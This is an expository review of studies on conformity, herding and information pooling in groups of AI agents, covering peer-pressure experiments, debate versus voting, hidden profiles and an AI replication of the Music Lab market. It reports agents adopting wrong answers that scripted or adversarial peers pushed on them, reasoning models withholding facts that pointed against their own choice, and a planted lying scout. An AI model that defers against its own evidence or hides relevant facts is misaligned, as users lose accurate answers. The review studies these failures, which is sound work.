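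### Whose answer an agent follows

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) found that agents changed their answers most often when they had low confidence in them and gave the peer's answer a fairly high probability. They tested mainly GPT-4o mini, taking the probability it assigned to each option as its confidence. They then showed it one peer's answer, chosen from the model's own ranking of the options. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer's answer was the model's second choice and 29% of the time when it was the model's last choice.

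Cho and colleagues call the latter probability "perceived confidence" in the peer. The peers never said how sure they were, so the gap is between two of the model's own judgements. The result fits an agent that weighs evidence, because a peer's opinion should sway a close decision more easily than a clear one. The 29% is harder to justify, since one unexplained opinion should rarely make the least likely option the most likely.

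Descriptions of the peer had a smaller effect. A peer described as having a graduate degree changed 51% of answers, compared with 46% for one described as having a high school diploma. Relevant expertise mattered more on hard science questions, where a peer described as an expert in the field changed 72% of answers and one described as an expert in another field changed 46%.

The format of the peers' answers affected whether the model switched its own. When given a count or a percentage, the model mostly switched only if opponents outnumbered supporters. When given a list of names or individual answers, this threshold was less sharp, and the model usually kept its answer if it had three supporters, however many opponents there were. It switched most often when peers gave reasons, particularly on factual questions. It also switched more often when opponents were listed before supporters, although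 the information was the same.

Cho and colleagues then had groups of five agents answer factual questions on which the model was unsure. In one version, each agent read answers with reasons from peers with graduate degrees, with the opposing answers first. In the other, each agent read answers without reasons from peers with high school diplomas, with the supporting answers first. Agents changed 63% of their answers in the first version and 36% in the second. Groups in the first version were unanimous on 54% of questions, and 54% of those unanimous answers were right. Groups in the second version were unanimous more often, on 69% of questions, but only 23% of those answers were right. The reasons probably explain much of the first version's higher accuracy, since they gave agents something to check, but the design changed three things at once and can't separate their effects.

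In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made the final decision after reading answers with short reasons from five peers. Some peers answered honestly, and others were told to argue for a particular wrong answer. The experiments varied the number of these opponents, their ability and the length of their arguments. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy. In the questions on race, the text didn't contain enough information to answer them, so the right choice was "unknown".

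| Deciding agent and questions | 0 opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| o4-mini, race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 54% | 51% | 48% | 41% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B, science and mathematics | 38% | 38% | 34% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

Accuracy usually fell most steeply once opponents made up three or more of the five peers, and this was also true for the reasoning model o4-mini. But the prompts told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses" of the others, and some told it to combine their views into one conclusion. An agent that endorses five matching answers is arguably following those instructions. The results are better estimates of what happens in a system built to summarise its members' views than of how readily an agent gives up its own view.

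More capable opponents reduced accuracy more, although the deciding agent was not told which models had written the arguments. On a broad set of academic questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 30% correctly against three opponents running the same model and 23% against three running the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A lone opponent was also more persuasive when it wrote more. When its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the social-bias questions fell by three to four percentage points. The 14B model's accuracy fell by about ten points where the text contained the answer and barely changed where it did not. Longer arguments usually contain more claims, so the agent may have responded to the claims or to the length.

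Agents also respond to who their peers are said to be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions along with the answers of seven peers, who all agreed on a wrong answer. The tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled. The rate was 16.4% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, such as Llama models for a Llama, but this increase was not statistically significant. It fell to 6.9% when the peers were labelled as GPT models, a statistically significant drop. The models thus seem to discount answers from another family more than they favour answers from their own.

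The models followed peers labelled as AI assistants 17.4% of the time and peers labelled as human 11.8%. Even meaningless groups had an effect. Models told they belonged to Group Blue followed a Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a Green one 4.2%. A 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues found the same pattern in people, but the effect was much larger, with conformity of 58% towards their own group and 8% towards another.

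A correct ally did not reduce the models' conformity as it had reduced that of Asch's participants. Averaged over the three kinds of label, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally to the other, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% with no ally. Adding a dissenting agent to protect a system from groupthink could therefore increase conformity if the agent's label marks it as an outsider.

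### The right evidence in the reasoning, the wrong answer at the end

Some of Asch's participants knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for the same behavior in language models by comparing their written reasoning with their final answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all much more capable than the models in BenchForm. The models had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a computer log. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess. Some prompts added that two, three or five named AI auditors had unanimously agreed on it.

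The auditors were fictional, and the model read a fixed text about them rather than interacting with a live group. Shehata and Li point out that peers' messages also reach an agent as text in a real multi-agent system. The format is the same, but a live peer can respond to an objection, and a peer that offers reasons gives the agent something to check.

GPT-5.4 showed the clearest case, on prompts built around software bug reports. It was always right when the text mentioned no auditors, and right 97% of the time when the text mentioned one auditor who had endorsed nothing. When two auditors in the text agreed on the wrong identifier, its accuracy fell to 23%, and it adopted that identifier in 74% of trials. Its reasoning still cited much of the evidence for the right answer. Another AI model scored the reasoning from 1, for citing none of the three facts that supported the right answer,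 to 5, for citing all of them, and the average was 3.4.

Shehata and Li conclude that the model worked out the right answer and then deliberately gave the wrong one to satisfy the group. The scores support a weaker claim. The trials in which the model gave in must have averaged at least 2.8, even if every trial in which it resisted scored 5, so in many of them the model cited relevant facts and still adopted the auditors' answer. But a model can cite a fact without completing the derivation, and the average doesn't show how often the model completed it or why it gave in. The model could have found its own derivation less convincing than a verdict from two auditors whose stated job was to correct its errors. The controlled study of peer messages described earlier found the same mismatch between reasoning and answer.

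Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong identifier under any condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the same prompts fell only to 83%. On prompts built around ordinary conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 98% to 25% when the text mentioned a single auditor with no opinion. It adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those trials, so most of its errors did not come from copying.

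Shehata and Li also describe two auditors as the point at which GPT-5.4's judgement collapses. But prompts with fewer than two auditors included no claim of agreement, so the design can't separate the effect of a second auditor from the effect of that claim. Adding more auditors did not increase the pressure, since accuracy on the bug-report prompts rose from 23% with two to 37% with five. The auditors' model family had no consistent effect. Five auditors described as GPT-5.4 misled GPT-5.4 more than five described as Claude on the bug-report prompts, but less on prompts built around general research questions.

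### Why models switch

An agent that only weighed evidence would often follow a unanimous group. Suppose the agent and six peers each answer a four-option question correctly half the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Each vote then triples the odds of its option relative to any other. If all six peers choose one answer and the agent chooses another, the odds are 243 to 1 in the group's favour. Six independent peers would agree on a wrong answer only about once in 15,000 questions, so an agent that kept its own answer against theirs would nearly always be wrong. In experiments with scripted peers, the group is wrong because the experimenter chose its answer, while in deployment the more likely cause is that the peers are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes.

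Many of the results fit this account. Models switch more when they are less sure, when a peer's answer seems plausible and when the peers have been right before, and they distrust peers who have been wrong. But some of their weights are clearly wrong, as the decision weights from the urn-style stories also suggested. Models give weight to membership in Group Blue, which is not evidence of accuracy, and to the order of the answers, which shouldn't matter.

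Another possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Companies train models partly on human ratings of their answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement. Shehata and Li cite earlier research that links this kind of training to deferential behaviour. The habit of agreeing with users could extend to other models. Sycophancy would also explain why models defer to auditors who are about to judge their work. It would explain why models change their answers even when nobody has offered an alternative, since a repeated question can suggest that the questioner disliked the first answer.

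The evidence for a general habit of agreeing with peers is weaker. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed AI peers more than human ones, although training on human ratings should favour deference to people. Cho and colleagues found that a model changed 55% of its answers on factual questions whether it was told "Please be agreeable", told "Please be stubborn" or given neither instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also trained on human preferences, so such training does not make deference inevitable. Giving the same peer answers to one model before and after that training would test the explanation directly.

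Models may also copy because of how they produce text. A language model continues the text it is given, and six lines ending in "(B)" may make another "(B)" more likely, regardless of their source. This could help explain why some small models followed unanimous peers almost every time, and why longer arguments and the order of answers had an effect.

Repetition can't be the whole cause of switching. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, a single sentence such as "5 agents think the answer is B" produced about as much switching on factual questions as five separate statements, and it made the model respond more consistently to the number of peers. Shehata and Li's prompts contained the wrong identifier even without auditors, but no model then adopted it more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini found it persuasive when the text said that others had agreed on it. Those models were responding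 to what the text said about their peers, which favours evidence-weighing or learned deference over simple imitation. Neither experiment can separate these two explanations, because a model could either treat the auditors' reported agreement as evidence or simply defer to it.

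## Group discussion and facts that only one agent holds

In a real discussion, unlike in the experiments with scripted peers, agents can question one another and share facts that nobody else has. The best-studied form is multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a few rounds, the answer with the most votes becomes the group's answer.

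In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues made the early case for this method by running three copies of ChatGPT through two rounds of debate. On sums with six two-digit numbers, debate gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 67% for a single agent and 69% for a vote without debate. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 85% for debate, 77% for a single agent and 81% for a vote, and the four-point gap between debate and voting was about the size of the margin of error on each figure. Sometimes all the agents started with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather agreeable, and prompts encouraging them to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers.

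### Debating and voting compared

The discussion and the final vote could each make a debating group more accurate than one agent. Measuring the effect of the discussion alone requires comparing the vote after the debate with the vote the same agents would have cast at the start. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) made this comparison for groups of three agents that debated for two rounds. The agents ran GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B or the weaker Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten line-ups.

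| Group | Common-sense questions | Academic questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

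Across all ten line-ups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on common-sense questions. Many, but not all, of the changes are small enough to be sampling error. The group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell to 28% on academic questions, although a Mistral working alone scored 34%.

Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and those that had kept a right answer in the first round were more likely to give it up in the second. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it, which is also what we would expect if it were weighing evidence. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. Changes from right to wrong answers did not become less common, and in many cases they became more common. This is some evidence against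 the idea that the agents knew the right answer and gave it up to be agreeable, though an imaginary payoff may not motivate a language model.

The clearest gains came in mixed groups, but GPT-4o mini still did better alone, scoring 93.2% on school mathematics and 82.6% on academic questions. Debate recovered part of the accuracy that the group had lost by giving weaker models a vote.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with several forms of debate, using five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a plain vote averaged 76.9% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Longer debates tended to be less accurate. When every Qwen agent read every other agent's answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

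Qwen's entire gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the version of debate with the best average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. Du and colleagues had found debate's largest advantage over voting on arithmetic, so the type of task can't by itself explain why the results differ. In their experiment, a vote among three agents was barely more accurate than one agent, which left many mistakes for debate to correct. Qwen's mistakes were scattered enough for five voters to outvote nearly all of them. With Llama, the vote led by about two points even without arithmetic. Debate therefore seldom adds much to a vote, and two rounds of it require three times as many answers from the models.

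Choi, Zhu and Li explain this with a model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. The agent's opinion is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time, and it adds a matching ball for every answer it reads. If it reads five answers from agents with identical urns, on average three will be right and two wrong. It would then have nine balls for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60%. A particular group may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays at 60%, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

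If debate leads five such agents to agree before they vote, the group loses the benefit of independent votes and is right 60% of the time instead of 68%.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly level from round to round. But the model leaves out the reasons agents give, and an agent that could tell good arguments from bad ones would move towards the truth. Choi, Zhu and Li tested how much this could help by using the answer key to make agents keep any right answer they reached. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68% instead of 50%. In practice, agents have no answer key and must spot mistakes themselves, so debate should help most where mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. The gains of some mixed groups in school mathematics fit this. Agents given different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, also gained slightly from debate on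 medical questions, scoring 84% compared with 82% for a vote.

### Drifting towards the larger or abler side

Many debates concern questions with no answer key. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 2,600 debates on five contested topics, including universal basic income and the death penalty. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o named the debater it found most persuasive.

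The neutral agent was somewhat biased, so the fairest figures average the debates in which a side argued for the proposal and those in which it argued against. When both sides used the same model, a side with two debaters won 62% to 65% of turns against a side with one. When the sides were equal in number, the side with the more capable model won 67% of turns. A side with both advantages won 79%, and a single more capable debater facing two weaker ones won 62%.

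The neutral agent may have sided with the majority by chance rather than conformity. It picked one of three debaters, so a random pick would land on the larger side 67% of the time. Capability had a much clearer effect, since a random pick would choose the lone capable debater only 33% of the time. But more capable models probably argue better, and being persuaded by better arguments is not a fault. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the drift made the neutral agent's judgement worse.

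*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found that the agent who spoke first had an outsize influence on the group's decision, even when the instructions emphasized that agents should argue for their own positions. Agents in the minority mostly adopted the majority's view when they reflected afterwards. Having an ally did not prevent this, although it largely does in people.

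### The hidden profile

Discussion, unlike voting, lets agents share what they know. Suppose three agents must choose between two hosting companies, A and B. All three know that A is cheaper and has faster servers. Only the first knows that B makes daily backups, only the second that B has had no failures this year, and only the third that B answers support calls at night. If every point counts equally, each agent sees two points for A and one for B, so all three vote for A. Together, however, they know three points for B and only two for A.

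Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used it to study why groups of people often fail to pool what they know. They argued that discussion tends to dwell on facts everyone already has and facts that support what members already prefer. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), confirmed that groups discuss shared facts far more than unique ones and find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision was affected only by how much unshared information it discussed.

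Groups of language models have similar trouble. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles and tested 15 models. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People took part in three of the tasks, which allows a direct comparison:

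| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1. For most of the benchmark, Li and colleagues chose tasks that had misled agents before any discussion, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

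Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time.

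Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, though the scores look more like one large jump than a steady increase. Li and colleagues found no reliable link between individual reasoning ability and group performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on their benchmark, at 67%, but versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

### Facts never told and facts not heeded

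A group can miss a hidden profile because the agent with a decisive fact never mentions it, or because the agent shares the fact and the others still stick to their choice. Anthropic describes both failures but gives no separate figures for them.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of unshared facts by making every agent list all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. Only asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on the three tasks that people had also tried. The agents didn't know that the others held different facts, so they had little reason to think their own facts would be new to the group. Telling them that the others held different facts brought accuracy to only 36.7%.

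Even when agents must disclose their facts at the start, they may not heed facts that emerge later, after the group has formed a view. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separately measured how often agents shared enough facts to identify the right answer and how often the group then chose it. A group's accuracy is roughly the product of these two rates. For example, if agents share enough facts in half of all cases and choose correctly in 80% of those, the group is right about 40% of the time.

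GPT-4o mini shared enough facts more often than the models that reason step by step before answering, but it used them less well. The reasoning models tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the right answer. As a result, GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion, even though it was the weaker model.

Mansuri and colleagues also derived a condition for a small, correct minority to win over a group. It depends on three rates:

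- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer in private.
- *γ* is the net rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones.

In each round, the correct minority loses a share *ca* of its members through silence and gains a share (1 − *c*)*γ* through open disagreement. It therefore grows only if *c* is below

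c* = γ / (γ + a).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% in the next round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates by asking each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for one that nobody else would see. They used nine models, with instructions that ranged from answering honestly to valuing cohesion. The further *c* rose above a group's threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third.

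Mansuri and colleagues found that forcing agents to hide all disagreement nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing agents to voice all their disagreement improved only one of the four models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private. Turning off step-by-step reasoning helped groups more, because agents then privately adopted the majority's answer less often.

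### One liar among four scouts

An agent that believes every claim made by only one other agent is easy to deceive, and Anthropic tested for this weakness too. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions about things it could not observe, such as which of two routes was faster. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported part of the truth, but one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

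As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one of trusting everyone and one of ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule.

Anthropic argues that making agents more or less sceptical in general could not fix both this failure and the hidden-profile one. More suspicious agents would resist the liar but would also be more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows about B's backups, while more trusting agents would listen to that colleague but also believe the liar. People handle this by making trust conditional. For example, a court gives less weight to a witness who has a stake in the outcome, but it will still hear one witness who contradicts many.

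Models can respond very differently to a general instruction to disagree. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to oppose the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

The trade-off applies only to facts that somebody has mentioned, since trust doesn't help if nobody shares the fact. An agent could also learn to tell the two situations apart. The lying scout contradicts what others report about the same route, while the lone fact in a hidden profile contradicts only the conclusion others have drawn. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at resisting liars without starting to ignore lone dissenters.

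## Song recommendations with visible counts

Agents that never talk to one another may still see counts of earlier choices. In the 2000s, sociologists built an artificial music market called Music Lab to study how such counts affect people. In October 2026, a team from Cornell and Stanford repeated the design with AI agents.

In the original study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play as many songs as they liked and download any of them free. A random fifth of the visitors entered an independent world, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. The others entered one of eight influence worlds, each with about 700 people, where the menu also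 showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately.

The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds.

Success was more unequal in all 16 influence worlds than in the independent ones. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all songs have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one song takes everything. It rose from 0.25 to 0.35 in the grid experiment and from 0.20 to 0.51 in the ranked one, according to *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Success also became harder to predict. In the ranked experiment, a song's share of downloads differed by an average of 1.3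 percentage points between two influence worlds, compared with 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent world. The average song's share was only 2.1%. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

### How the human markets recovered

The distortion shrank as the experiments went on. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent world's. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked one. Samples drawn from the independent world itself reached only 0.79 and 0.75 in the second half, so the grid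 worlds had recovered almost completely and the ranked worlds most of the way.

Van de Rijt thinks the early errors came from the number of songs on offer. The first visitors faced 48 unknown songs, tried a few and mostly missed the best ones. When somebody found a good song and downloaded it, its download count rose and more people tried it.

This kind of recovery requires people to judge a song for themselves once they hear it. Krumme and colleagues found indirect evidence that they did. Their simulation closely reproduced the market's inequality and unpredictability by letting counts and screen position affect which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after playing it. Consistent with this, people in the original ranked experiment downloaded 40% of the songs they played when they could see counts and 39% when they could not.

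In a later Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts swapped the counts partway through, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular one, and so on down the list. The swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the better song then gained ground.

Whether a population recovers depends on how strongly people respond to popularity. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over a better song B if they saw no counts, but 95% of the early visitors happen to choose A. If later visitors' choices fall halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. Once there have been as many later visitors as early ones, A's share falls to 75%, so it attracts still fewer people, and eventually B leads. A keeps its lead only if there is some share above one half at which newcomers choose A at least that often. Asch's participants responded to the majority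 much too weakly for that, since they went along with even a unanimous majority in only about a third of their answers.

When people respond sharply to small majorities, the better option is much less certain to recover after a worse one gets ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect as the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it moves from just behind its rival to just ahead. The paper proves that the worse option can keep its lead permanently whenever this jump exceeds the difference in appeal. Suppose 40% choose A and 60% choose B when the two are level, a difference of 20 percentage points. With a jump of 30 points, A's chance just after it takes the lead is 40% plus half the jump, or 55%, so its lead grows. With a jump of 10 points, the chance is 45%, and the lead disappears. In three sets of human experiments,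 comparing the jump with the difference in appeal predicted most of the cases in which a worse option could keep its lead. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o mini showed a similar jump once opponents outnumbered supporters.

Music Lab ended too early to show whether its worlds would have become identical. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked market from 2,500 plays to 100,000, the average difference in a song's share between worlds fell only from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.8. A world can therefore move towards the songs people like and still keep some of the effects of early chance.

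### A market of 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran the same kind of market with 13 language models. A music generator wrote 48 new songs for the experiment, so no model could have seen them in training. The agents read the titles and lyrics but heard no music.

Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It then saw all 48 titles and picked four. In a second prompt, it read the full lyrics of those four songs and said yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent arrived.

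Each model had 12,960 agents, split among 17 worlds. The independent world held 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the counts appeared beside the titles, which were in a new random order for every agent. Another eight worlds of the same size also showed the counts, but listed the songs from most to least recommended. Agents never saw other worlds or exchanged messages.

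The counts came from the agents' own recommendations, not from scripted peers with fixed answers, so the design creates a feedback loop. If a few early agents happen to recommend a song, its higher count can lead more agents to pick and read it, and some of them recommend it and raise the count again. The limit of four songs strengthens the loop, because an agent can't recommend a song it hasn't picked. Agents may still follow their own taste, so a popular song can keep gaining recommendations without an information cascade in the strict sense.

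The independent world is essential because good songs would collect high counts even if nobody copied. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) illustrates this problem with a simulated social network. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier likes, reposts and quotes was associated with roughly hundredfold higher odds that an agent would engage with it, but some of that association may come from the appeal of the posts themselves.

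### Three measures on three songs

Hashemi and colleagues used a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal, and then measured three different things about the influence worlds. An invented market with three songs shows how they work:

| Song | Independent share | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | World 1, first 100 recommendations | World 1, last 100 recommendations |
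|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% | 80% | 10 | 30 |
| Y | 30% | 70% | 10% | 75 | 65 |
| Z | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15 | 5 |

**Divergence** measures how far a world's recommendations have moved from independent choices. If *p* is a song's share in the influence world and *q* its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

*p* × ln(*p*/*q*).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.34 for world 1 and 0.20 for world 2. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count because the formula doesn't work if a song has a share of zero.

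**Unpredictability** measures how much worlds differ from one another. For each song, take the difference in its share between every pair of worlds, ignoring the sign, and average over all pairs and then over all songs:

U = average over songs of the average over pairs of |*p*(world j) − *p*(world k)|.

Two worlds form only one pair, so U is the average of that pair's differences across the songs. The differences are 0.6 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0 for Z, so U = 0.4. Multiplying U by half the number of songs gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to make the two worlds match, here 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

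**Self-correction** is the change in rank correlation with the independent order, a measure that van de Rijt used. For three songs without ties, the correlation is 1 minus a quarter of the summed squared differences in rank. The independent order is X, Y, Z. World 1 begins with the order Y, Z, X, which gives 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, and continues with Y, X, Z, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The change is +1, a strong correction, although Y is still far ahead of X, the song that agents like best. A positive change means that later choices fit the agents' own tastes better, but the leading song may still not be the one they like best.

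### How much the models herded

Every model's influence worlds diverged from its independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw counts on a randomly ordered list, and about four times when the list was ranked. Ranking raised the models' average divergence by about 65%, so human divergence must have more than tripled for the ratio to fall that far.

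Reasoning models herded much less than the others. The table gives averages for five reasoning models and eight non-reasoning ones. Some figures are calculated from the published averages.

| | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, ranked list | about 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Choices to move to make two worlds match, ranked list | 30% | 37% | 70% |
| Correlation of final shares with appeal, counts only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
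| Correlation of final shares with appeal, ranked list | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of first 30 agents' choices with later ones, counts only | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of first 30 agents' choices with later ones, ranked list | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For scale, a world would have a divergence of 1.6 if every agent recommended the same song and that song had an independent share of 20%. Two halves of a model's independent world usually differed in only about 7% of recommendations. With a ranked list, two worlds of the same non-reasoning model shared less than a third of their recommendations on average.

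The models varied widely within each group. With a ranked list, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was more than eight times the human level. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in that condition. With counts alone, all 13 models were less predictable than people.

The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a world's later favourites better than the songs' appeal did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only counts (GPT-5 was the exception) and of all 13 when they saw a ranked list. In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, the correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and later agents' choices was 0.998, while the correlation between final shares and appeal was 0.12. GPT-5's correlations were 0.89 and 0.82. Early and late choices can correlate because the agents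 like the same songs, so the gap between the two correlations is a better sign of copying than the first correlation alone.

Human worlds corrected themselves in 15 of 16 cases, but only some of the models' worlds moved towards the independent ranking. Others moved away from it, and with a ranked list the average change was close to zero. GPT-5's worlds had less to correct because they already matched its independent choices fairly well. In the most lopsided worlds, any correction would be hard to detect because most songs had few recommendations and their order was partly chance. Each world also had only 720 agents, so the results don't show what would happen after several thousand.

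More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite index of general ability was −0.85 with a ranked list and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second correlation fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, diverged more than the other reasoning models with a ranked list, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent herding. The effects of reasoning and general ability are hard to separate because the reasoning models also scored much higher on the index, averaging 32 against 11.

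The reasoning models may also have been harder to sway because they had stronger shared favourites. In the independent worlds, their Gini coefficient was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for the non-reasoning models. If most agents would pick the same few songs anyway, a random early lead should matter less. People had much weaker shared favourites, with a coefficient of about 0.2, and still corrected themselves. Individual people may have had strong but differing tastes, and giving a fixed model an invented age and two favourite genres may not reproduce them.

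### Why the human comparison is rough

The human figures come from online music listeners in 2004 and 2005, most of them under 25, and no people did the agents' task. The listeners heard songs, chose how many to play and downloaded what they wanted to keep, whereas the agents read lyrics, had to pick four songs and gave up nothing by making recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched human experiment.

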